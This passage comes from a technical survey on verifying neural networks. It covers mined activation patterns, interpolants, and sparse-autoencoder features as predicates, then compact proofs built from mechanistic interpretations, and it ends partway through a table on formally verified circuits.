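Geng and colleagues took seven images with known adversarial examples and proved that, for six of them, no input within a distance of 0.3 of the image both follows the pattern and gets the wrong label. The proof does not make the network more robust, because the adversarial examples still fool it but don't follow the pattern. To benefit from the guarantee, a system would have to check the pattern on every input and treat a mismatch as a warning. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) lists such run-time monitoring among the uses of its tool, which infers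 rules from neurons' values as well as their signs.

The pattern partially defines what this network classifies as a 1, though Geng and colleagues call it a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit itself. At δ = 0.99, between one and four test images with a different label also followed the pattern for each of the other nine digits.

### Removing neurons from a pattern

Mined patterns contain many neurons that the proof does not need. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) drop one neuron at a time, call the verifier, and put the neuron back if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. Dropping a neuron can only enlarge the set of inputs the pattern covers, so a neuron that was necessary early on remains necessary later, and one pass is enough. This method reverses abstraction refinement by starting with a detailed predicate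 and coarsening it.

For the digit 0, one pass reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of test images that follow it from 72% to 99%. This took 751 calls to the verifier. Dropping random groups of neurons took only 33 calls and left a pattern of 532 neurons, which 93% of the test images follow. These shares may overstate what the verifier proved, because the paper's definition also accepts patterns that guarantee the output only near a given image.

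The estimated volume of the region grew by a factor of about 10^8. This is a modest increase in a space with 784 dimensions, where lengthening each side of a box by 2.4% has the same effect.

A pattern of 480 neurons is still very long, and verifiers can't yet handle this task on large networks. For VGG-19, whose fully connected layers have 8,192 neurons, Geng and colleagues estimated the necessary neurons from adversarial examples without proving that the resulting patterns were sufficient.

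### Interpolants

Craig interpolation, the standard source of new predicates in software, can produce any combination of linear inequalities, not just a list of signs. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, start from one input and extract a condition that guarantees the same class for many others. Their small example has three inputs between 0 and 4:

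- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
- y₁ = h₁ − 4h₂ and y₂ = 4h₂ − h₁

At the input (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so y₁ = 5, y₂ = −5 and the network chooses class 1. We can work out an interpolant by hand:

1. State a query that has no solution. Formula A fixes the input: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3. Formula B contains the network, the input ranges and the violation y₂ > y₁, which means 4h₂ > h₁.
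2. Prove the contradiction. Since h₁ is never negative, B requires h₂ to be positive, and therefore −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ > 0. But A makes this sum equal to −3.
3. Extract the formula. A's contribution to the contradiction is x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3, which is an interpolant. The proof would also have worked with the weaker condition x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0, which is another.
4. Read off the region. The first condition guarantees class 1 on 32% of the input cube, and the second on 83%. The network actually chooses class 1 on 91% of it.

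An explanation that gives each input its own interval cannot express this relation between the three inputs. If we widen the intervals around the same point as far as possible, in the order x₂, x₁, x₃, we get x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3 with x₂ free, which covers only 24% of the cube.

The method of Labbaf and colleagues needs one solver call per explanation. For a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack, this took 0.04 seconds on average, compared with 40 calls and 0.53 seconds for intervals. But the running time rose quickly with depth, even between one and four hidden layers.

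In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) fix some neurons to the sign they have at the starting input, so the solver has fewer cases to consider. Adding the fixed signs to the final formula keeps it correct for the original network. To choose which neurons to leave free, they find a nearby input that the network classifies differently and check which neurons change sign. These techniques let them explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle.

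All these formulas are about inputs because the cut is at the input layer. If we cut the small network after its hidden layer, one interpolant is h₁ ≥ 4h₂, a predicate about hidden neurons. Here it only restates the output property, because only a linear layer remains after the cut. In a deeper network, a cut further from the output could be more informative. Kolárik and colleagues tried this in a small experiment that treated the layers as successive steps of a program and searched for a predicate at each step. Fixing neurons let them solve problems that otherwise timed out.

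### How far a predicate can be reused

Rümmer distinguishes an intermediate assertion, which splits one run of a program in two, from a loop invariant, which must also stay true after every pass through the loop. Since a feedforward network has no loops, predicates about a hidden layer are intermediate assertions. They can save work only if several queries share the second half of the proof.

This happened to some extent on ACAS Xu, where the same pattern was the best choice for all three properties because they required the same advisory. But the pattern covered only part of two of the regions.

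The interval templates that Das and colleagues tested cut a proof in the same way. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) proves that reusing a verified template is sound no matter how the tool chose it. A template near the input saves more work, but fewer queries fit it.

Das and colleagues measured the time saved on 75,000 queries for each of ten images per network. With templates in fixed layers, verification was up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and up to 14% slower on others, where few queries fitted a template. Their tool FastCert uses 200 sample queries to select the layers or to turn templates off. It reached a speedup of 2.10 and limited slowdowns to a few per cent. Each template can be reused for many perturbations, but only of a single image.

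Class patterns apply beyond a single image, and the best ones hold over the whole input space. But each pattern is specific to one set of weights, so retraining the network would require a new proof and probably a new pattern. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents this as a reason to derive specifications from existing algorithms for the same task. Those specifications can apply to other networks, and people can check them against what they know about the task.

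### Whether people can read them

People can understand some of these predicates when they are translated back to the inputs, provided there are few inputs, although the proofs don't require anyone to understand them. For example, Gopinath and colleagues derived a rule from a second-layer pattern for ACAS Xu. Under this rule, the network advises "clear of conflict" for one particular distance and pair of angles, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Domain experts confirmed that the rule was valid and new to them.

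Interpolants are harder to read. The heart-attack network's interpolants averaged 51 inequalities. Labbaf and colleagues reduced this to about four for one type of interpolant, but doing so took 17 seconds instead of 0.04. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, the algorithms that generalized beyond the original image produced formulas with between 209 and 67,000 inequalities, and attempts to simplify them timed out. Fixing neurons did not solve this problem, and Kolárik and colleagues describe their formulas as large and complex. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) obtains short, readable predicates about hidden layers by replacing logical implication with a statistical one, so it no longer provides a proof.

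Reading a proof can still reveal something that the verifier does not check. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, found that robustness proofs for networks with standard training rely on spurious input features. Proofs for networks trained to be provably robust filtered out meaningful features as well as spurious ones. Proofs for networks that combined adversarial and provably robust training were the best at keeping the meaningful features and discarding the spurious ones. All of these proofs are valid, but understanding what they rely on gives a person more reason to trust some of the networks than others.

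## What an interpretable feature must supply to serve as a predicate

A pattern mined from hidden neurons can fix hundreds of signs, even when it omits those its proof does not need. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks compute internally, look for features that could also serve as predicates. A feature is a direction or function of the hidden values that represents one understandable property. One feature might replace many signs, but only if it comes with facts that a verifier can compute.

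### Sparse autoencoders

The usual way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a layer's hidden vector h as a sum of a few features. It has two parts:

- The encoder computes the feature values, z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc). The activation function σ sets most of them to zero.
- The decoder rebuilds the hidden vector, ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction.

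Training reduces the squared length of the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, while keeping few features active. Features usually far outnumber neurons, to allow for superposition.

The two-neuron example of superposition had h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a + c, where a is common and b and c are rare. A hand-made SAE for it could have these features:

| Feature | Encoder | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂) | (1, 1) |
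| B | ReLU(h₁ − h₂) | (1, 0) |
| C | ReLU(h₂ − h₁) | (0, 1) |

If a is 2 and the others are absent, h is (2, 2). Only A is active, with value 2, and the reconstruction is exact. If b is 1 as well, h is (3, 2). Now A is 2.5 and B is 1, so the decoder returns (3.5, 2.5), which is too high by 0.5 in both coordinates.

The natural predicate is "feature i exceeds t". With a ReLU encoder and t at or above zero, this is true exactly when wᵢ·h + bᵢ > t, where wᵢ is the feature's row of encoder weights and bᵢ is its bias, so the hidden vector h must lie on one side of a hyperplane. "B exceeds 0.5" means h₁ > h₂ + 0.5, which compares two neurons much as `new = old` compares two variables. The fixed list of sign predicates in branch and bound includes no such comparison unless some later neuron happens to compute the same difference.

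Other encoders complicate the definition. TopK, a common choice, keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A feature can then switch off because the values of other features have grown, even though its own weighted sum has not changed, so the predicate has to compare it with thousands of other features. A verifier would do better to use the weighted sum before the TopK step.

### What a verifier needs

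A feature predicate can need up to four things, depending on how the proof uses it:

1. An exact definition, including the weights, the threshold and the activation rule.
2. A bound on what the features leave out, valid for every input in the region.
3. Computable effects on later layers.
4. Relevance to the property, so that knowing the predicate's truth value makes the rest of the proof easier.

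A feature does not need an English label to serve as a predicate. SAEs meet the first requirement because their weights are known, but their training addresses the second only on average and does not address the fourth.

### Replacing the hidden vector with its features

The more ambitious use of an SAE is as an abstraction, where the verifier discards the hidden vector and keeps the features plus an unknown error e of length at most r. This is an over-approximation if the bound r holds throughout the region.

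Suppose a neuron in the next layer has a weight vector v of length 3, and the active feature contributes 2 to its input. The error e contributes v·e, which can be as large as 3r in either direction, where r bounds the length of e. If r is 0.5, the neuron's input lies between 0.5 and 3.5. The verifier can still prove that the neuron is on, but not that its input exceeds 1. After one layer, the error's contribution can already be three quarters as large as the feature's, and later weights may multiply it further.

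This worst case occurs only if the error points exactly along v. In a layer of 4,096 values, the width of Llama-3-8B, an error in a random direction would typically contribute about 1.5/√4096, or 0.02. A reconstruction can therefore work well on almost all inputs and still be useless for a proof.

Measuring r on data is not enough either. In the hand-made SAE, every sample without b or c has zero error, but the error can have length 0.71 if the region allows b and c to reach 1. A sound r must come from a verifier, which can attach the SAE to the network and bound h − ĥ. The verifier must then analyse the original layers as well as an encoder with thousands of units, so the abstraction could save work only if many queries shared the bound.

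The length of the error is also a crude measure because it ignores direction. If the next layer uses h₁ − h₂, its weight vector (1, −1) has length 1.41, and the calculation above allows an error of 1. The true error is zero, because the reconstruction raises both neurons by the same amount. Bounding v·e separately for each neuron in the next layer would account for direction, but would require one bound per neuron.

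### Splitting on a feature

A less ambitious use of a feature keeps the full network and ignores the decoder, so the reconstruction error doesn't matter. The verifier divides a query into the inputs where wᵢ·h + bᵢ is at least t and those where it is at most t, and proves the property in both cases. Every input belongs to at least one case, so a meaningless or mislabeled feature can waste time but can't make the proof unsound.

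Unlike a sign split, a feature split does not by itself make any ReLU linear. It helps only if the new constraint narrows the ranges of neurons that matter.

As a favourable case, suppose a feature's weighted sum s lies between −1 and 1, and ten neurons in the next layer each receive s plus a small term of their own between −0.1 and 0.1. The last column is the sum of the largest gaps between the neurons' upper lines and their true outputs.

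| Case | Range of the unsplit inputs | Unstable neurons | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1.1 to 1.1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| First neuron on | −0.2 to 1.1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| First neuron off | −1.1 to 0.2 | 9 | 1.5 |
| s at least 0.1 | 0 to 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| s between −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| s at most −0.1 | −1.1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two feature splits make all ten neurons linear except in a narrow middle band. A single sign split is also surprisingly effective, because one neuron's sign provides most of the information about s. However, the feature splits finish the outer cases at once, whereas sign splits must handle the remaining neurons one by one.

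Current verifiers could already accept such constraints. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended fast bound computation to linear constraints on the inputs, outputs and on/off states of neurons in any layer in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. They used it for cutting planes, which hold for the whole query, but noted that the procedure works for any constraint. On one hard image benchmark, their method, with cutting planes from an optimization solver, verified twice as many queries as the best tool of the 2021 competition.

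The clipping method of Zhou and colleagues can use a linear constraint on the network's inputs to tighten other neurons' bounds. Its GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver Gurobi at similar accuracy, and clipping cut the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The constraints used in these tests came from ordinary splits and from the property being verified, but the method also accepts constraints from other sources.

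### Splits that are not on a neuron's sign

The closest experimental evidence comes from a different kind of query, global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ of each other. A verifier for this property runs two copies of the network side by side. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first copy or the second. This split doesn't make a ReLU linear. If the neuron's input is larger by d in the first copy, its output there is larger by an amount between 0 and d, so part of the error remains.

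They compared their tool, SABRE, with two versions of it that split on the signs of single neurons. The table shows how many queries each solved, excluding those that needed no splitting.

| Network | Split on differences | Split on signs, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 12 and 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 23 and 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 6 and 8 |
| Traffic signs | 33 | 24 and 23 |
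| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 28 and 31 |

On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, even randomly chosen differences beat both sign rules (44 queries on ACAS Xu), so the type of split mattered more there than the choice among splits. Because the property is itself about a difference, this result supports choosing directions that match the property, not unusual directions in general. On CIFAR-10, the sign rules did clearly better than SABRE at the smallest ε, with 16 queries each to SABRE's 5, but worse at the largest, with 4 each to 8. Fukuda and colleagues connect SABRE's weakness at small ε to the CIFAR-10 network's many unstable neurons.

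SABRE is sound but incomplete, because splitting on differences may never remove all the error. A verifier that used feature splits could avoid this incompleteness by falling back on sign splits.

Other tools allow more kinds of split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) allows branching points other than zero, which splitting at a threshold t would require. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) splits along a hyperplane in the hypercube of hidden variables behind a zonotope, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) splits those variables directly, allowing the parts to overlap slightly. All these directions come from the verifier's own calculations, and SAE features would have to match or outperform them.

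### How much the features leave out

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced a hidden vector in Llama-3-8B with its SAE reconstruction, ran the rest of the model on it, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 16.97 bits per token.

| Layer replaced | Loss in bits per token | Same top prediction as the original |
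|---|---|---|
| None | 5.29 | |
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% |

The figures for early layers are close to what guessing would produce. They may exaggerate the problem, because the experiment applied a TopK rule to every SAE, including any trained with a different rule. This possible mismatch is also why the first requirement includes the activation rule. Results were better in other models, where replacing one layer raised the loss from 7.19 to 7.39 bits in GPT-2 Small and from 5.94 to 6.41 bits in Gemma-2B.

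Early layers did badly because their reconstructions were less accurate to begin with and the following layers amplified the errors. This amplification is the multiplication by later weights shown in the worked example, observed here in a real model.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also derive a certificate from such measurements. For layer 30, it guarantees with high probability that the original model's expected loss is at most 7.92 bits on text from the same source as the test data. This guarantee is about an average, which a few inputs with enormous errors would barely change, even though any one of them would invalidate r.

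### Whether another training run finds the same features

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close counterpart in the other SAE. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. SAEs with about 33,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and roughly 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of eight others. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features. ReLU SAEs, an older type trained with a penalty on feature values, were more consistent across starting weights than TopK SAEs.

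A later study reported more stable features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier percentage, because they matched only decoder directions and allowed several features to share a counterpart.

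The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide one region of the hidden space in different ways, just as the rotated linear layer could compute the same function with different neurons. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that SAEs can function alike with different features.

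Differences between SAE runs don't affect soundness, because each predicate refers to one fixed set of encoder weights. They do weaken the idea that an SAE recovers the variables the network itself uses. If two runs produce different lists of features, there is no reason to assume either list is complete, though it would be reasonable for a verifier to start with the features that appear in both.

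### Small changes, missed cases and causal tests

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for single-token changes that would switch chosen features on or off, and found them for over 60% of the features in most settings and about 90% when switching features off. After these changes, simple classifiers trained on the model's hidden values still recognized the general topic almost as often. Ordinary edits did less harm, since replacing a word with a synonym changed roughly 30% of the active features but flipped none of the chosen ones.

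For a verifier, a feature whose value flips when inputs are altered is like an unstable neuron. If the input region includes those altered inputs, the predicate does not hold throughout the region, so a proof that uses it as the intermediate condition at that layer fails at its first step. The verifier can still split on the feature, since each case covers one of its two values.

A feature can also stay off for inputs that fit its label. Paulo and Belrose recount an example from earlier research, in which an SAE has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The L feature may then stay off for "lion" because the "lion" feature activates instead. A person reading the proof might wrongly conclude from "the L feature is off" that a word does not start with L, although a verifier would never draw that conclusion.

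A convincing label is weak evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also yield plausible explanations. Causal tests are more informative because they measure the effect of changing a feature. When Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable features from the reconstruction, next-token prediction suffered far more than when they deleted four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to compensate for how rarely the unstable features are active. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

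Those tests use particular inputs, but verification requires knowing how a feature affects a bound. Li and colleagues choose sign splits using the neuron's coefficient in the relaxed bound instead of the original network's gradient, because a split is meant to tighten the relaxation. For the same reason, a tool should score features by how much splitting on them would tighten the bound.

### Alternatives to sparse autoencoders

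A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from sparse features of its input, rather than to reconstruct a hidden vector as an SAE does. Its features therefore account more directly for effects on later layers, which is the third requirement. But its predictions also have an error, which a proof would need to bound over the region. Li, Srinivas and colleagues expect transcoders to share the fragility of SAEs, though they did not test them.

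Parameter decomposition divides the weights into components, with the aim that only a few matter for any one input. If the components add up exactly to the original weights, an error appears only when the verifier drops the ones that seem not to matter, so it has to prove that they don't matter anywhere in the region.

Developers can instead train a weight-sparse model, in which most of the network's own weights are zero. The verifier then analyses the real network, so there is no reconstruction error. Each neuron also depends on few others, which supplies the local dependence that made the lock program easy. Xiao and colleagues' results with a penalty on weights suggest that this can help a great deal. However, this approach requires training a new model, and a proof about that model does not apply to an existing dense one.

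Laboratories still value features, but mainly as tools for investigation. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new variant. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's move towards work it can test on practical safety tasks with today's models. A feature can pass such a test even if there is no bound on what it misses.

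### The best case for features

Sparsity is the most obvious attraction, because with 64 features active, a neuron in the next layer receives at most 64 feature contributions, plus a constant and the error. But different inputs in a region can activate different features, and the verifier has to allow for all of them. In the layer-30 SAE for Llama-3-8B, no token activated more than 64 features, but 2.24 million tokens together activated 130,700 of the 131,072. A small region should involve far fewer, and the verifier could drop any feature it proves inactive throughout the region, as it does with neurons.

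Features could also provide a vocabulary that many queries share. The templates that Das and colleagues reused were tied to one image, whereas an SAE is trained once for a whole layer. A verifier might prove once that "feature i exceeds t" implies some output property, then reuse that proof for every region where the predicate holds. In the two-neuron example, "B exceeds 0.5" guarantees that h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5, and this works because the output depends only on that direction. In most networks the output will depend on other directions too. The reusable predicate would also have to bound those, and it could become as long as the mined patterns.

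People could use interpretable features to state properties, which they cannot do with sign patterns. Most image queries cover only small boxes around particular photographs. With a suitable feature, an engineer could require a certain output whenever the feature exceeds a threshold t, and a verifier could check this over a much larger region. The proof would cover only the inputs for which the feature exceeds t, which may not include every input the engineer had in mind.

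## Proofs and specifications built on interpretations

Researchers have stated properties of image classifiers in terms of understandable features. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) checked statements such as "if the network predicts a truck, wheels are more strongly present than wings". Others have used an interpretation of how a network works to shorten a proof about it. These proofs can be sound even if the interpretation is wrong, but so far they cover tiny networks, single layers or small regions.

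### "Has wheels" as a linear condition

Mangal and colleagues take their concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and its training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. They find a direction for "metallic" by averaging the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". An image's score for the concept is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction.

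The classifier they checked, ResNet18, has its own embedding of 512 numbers. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from ResNet18's embedding to CLIP's, so a solver can score concepts without analyzing CLIP's image encoder.

A two-dimensional example shows why comparing two concepts gives a linear condition. Suppose "wheels" has the direction (1, 0), "wings" has the direction (0, 1), and an image has the CLIP embedding (z₁, z₂). The two cosines are z₁ and z₂ divided by the embedding's length, which cancels when they are compared, so "wheels exceeds wings" means z₁ > z₂. If the fitted map is z₁ = w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = 2w₁, where w is ResNet18's embedding, the condition becomes w₂ > w₁. A fixed threshold on one cosine would not be linear, because the length would not cancel. Mangal and colleagues therefore define "has wheels" as wheels scoring higher than each of several irrelevant concepts.

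ResNet18 computes its class scores from the embedding with a single linear layer, so the solver needed only seconds per property. For trucks, it searched a box containing the embeddings of all dataset images that ResNet18 labels as trucks. It looked for a point where the network predicts "truck" but the comparison fails.

The properties held only in small regions, and most of the reported results measure how severely each property could be violated. Mangal and colleagues also tried 11 smaller boxes for trucks, based on mined patterns of active neurons. The violations were smaller in these boxes, and different boxes satisfied different properties. Two boxes satisfied all of the properties, but each contained only a single point.

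Such a proof is sound for the formula, but the connection between the formula and real wheels depends on CLIP and the fitted map. On test images, the map explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. If CLIP's direction for "wheels" partly represents roads, a solver could prove the formula even though the English sentence is false. The proof also doesn't cover images whose embeddings fall outside the box, although a system could check for this at runtime.

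### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used interpretation to shorten proofs about accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no ReLU neurons. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

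The head computes a weighted average of the four inputs. Gross and colleagues found that an input's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the integer increases by 1. If the two largest inputs are 60 and 58, the 60 gets about 12 times as much weight as the 58. The head then copies the input with the most weight to the output.

Each of their proofs combines a general theorem with a calculation on the network's weights. The theorem guarantees that the calculated number never exceeds the true accuracy. Wherever the proof does not compute the network's behaviour exactly, it assumes the worst, so a wrong account of the mechanism can lower the bound but can't make it unsound. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations in the calculation, and compared 102 strategies of three kinds:

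- The brute-force proof runs the network on every input.
- The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To cover the input (5, 60, 12, 30), it is enough to check sequences that end in 30, have 60 as their maximum and contain at most one of 5 and 12. This leaves at most 64³, or about 262,000, combinations of three integers.
- The sub-cubic proofs avoid listing combinations of three integers. They treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst for each part.

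| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without separating averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The cubic proof also uses little of the interpretation, since the weighted average is part of the architecture. Most of the saving therefore came from understanding how such transformers work in general, not from what these particular ones had learned.

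The last two rows show how much a better way of bounding the worst case can help. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Let f be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, and let g be −1 or 1 when y = 0 and 9 or 11 when y = 1, depending on z. Adding the separate minima gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low because they occur at different values of y. If we first move the average of g for each y into f, the first part is always 10 and the remainder is at least −1. The bound is then 9, the true minimum. This works when g depends mainly on y, and the interpretation showed where in the network such a pattern occurs.

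### Structureless noise

The attention weights depend on a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the whole product by its largest component, which was about 620 times as large as the next. Approximating each matrix separately took less computation, but the proof then had to allow for the worst combination of the four errors. The error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

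Gross and colleagues call these leftover errors structureless noise. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10. A proof can use the smaller number only if it shows that the errors largely cancel. Computing the full product would show this, but the shorter proof was supposed to avoid doing so. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

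Long proofs are less of an obstacle now that AI systems can write machine-checked proofs of millions of lines. But brute force remains impossible for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal" and is looking for alternatives. Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic arguments about typical errors as one option, which could give much tighter estimates but would not be sound.

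### Group operations and modular addition

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network must output the result of combining them. Their verifier takes an explanation and uses it in four steps:

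1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer. Under their explanation all inputs are equivalent by symmetry, so one run is enough.
3. Bound the difference between the outputs of the idealized and trained networks.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin exceeds the difference.

The same argument transfers a proof from a compressed network to its original, but here the smaller description comes from an interpretation. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and its advantage should grow for larger groups. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for about half. An earlier explanation, in which each neuron responds equally to every member of certain subsets of rearrangements, always gave a lower bound of 0%.

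Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof does not refute an explanation, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. But the failures led them to examine the remaining networks more closely, and many deviated from the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that are a necessary part of it.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. They found that the 512 ReLU neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the approximation error without trying every pair of numbers. For the main network, they proved that the relative error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency of the curve, while the true error was 3% to 5%. In other networks, where the description fitted well, the median bound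 was 40%, compared with 85% from a naive method. The bounds are still very loose, and they cover only part of one layer's computation.

### From toy tasks to language models

People had to write each of these explanations by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features: A compact proofs perspective* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs several layers from one set of features. As in the error bounds for merged networks, each layer can multiply the error from earlier layers and then adds its own.

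Part of the added error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and their effects cannot be analyzed one at a time through a ReLU. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total feature input on average. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

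A feature-based proof also needs a bound on what the features leave out. Ladner and Althoff (2026) computed such bounds in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a given sentence, they took the hidden vectors produced by rewording it, built a set around them, and bounded the largest error an autoencoder or transcoder could make in any coordinate.

For an early layer of GPT-2, the proved bound on the sparse autoencoder's error was typically below 1 per coordinate. Rewording the sentence changed GPT-2's own hidden values by about the same amount. The bounds were larger for later layers, where attacks also found larger actual errors, so the verifier's imprecision was not the only cause. An error of 1 per coordinate can still be too large for a proof after later weights multiply it.

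Training with the verifier's bounds in the loss reduced the proved error by about 90% for one layer, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the input changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. The hidden sets come from sampled rewordings at each layer, not from bounds carried through the network, so the proofs do not yet cover every rewording or the whole model.

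### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers usually support their explanations with experiments instead of proofs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a common theory for many of these experiments. A researcher proposes a simple high-level model, such as a short algorithm, and maps its variables to parts of the network. The map is correct if changing a variable and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect on the output.

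One standard test is the interchange intervention, which swaps hidden values between two runs. Suppose the high-level model sets S = a and outputs S + c, while the network computes h = ReLU(2a − 1) and outputs h + c. The researcher maps S to h and tests inputs where a and c are each 0 or 1.

1. Run the network on the source input a = 1, c = 0 and record h, which is 1.
2. Run it on the base input a = 0, c = 1, but replace h with the recorded 1. The output is 1 + 1 = 2.
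3. Make the same swap in the high-level model. S is 1 and c is 1, so the output is also 2.

The results match for all 16 pairs of source and base inputs. But at a = 0.5 and c = 0, the network outputs 0 and the high-level model outputs 0.5. The network violates a property of the high-level model, that the output is at least a whenever c is nonnegative. A property proved on the high-level model can therefore be false for the network. The same can happen when neurons are merged because they agree on sample data.

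A sound abstraction must cover every input in the region but need not describe the mechanism. Causal abstraction requires the mechanisms to match, and if they matched exactly at every input, proofs would transfer in full. However, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the aim for large models is only approximate causal abstraction.

Passing such tests can also be weak evidence about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues took the interventions that earlier researchers had used to support the subset explanation and repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results again seemed to support it.

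### Circuits with provable guarantees

A verifier can replace some of these samples with whole regions. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) did this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components thought to be responsible for some behaviour. They set everything outside the circuit to zero, joined the circuit to the full network, and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ throughout a region.

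Their basic algorithm starts with all the components and removes each one if the test still passes without it. They compared a version that tests sample inputs with one that requires a proof. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sample-based circuits that held over the region | Components, sample-based | Components, proved | Seconds, proved |
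|---|---|---|---|---|
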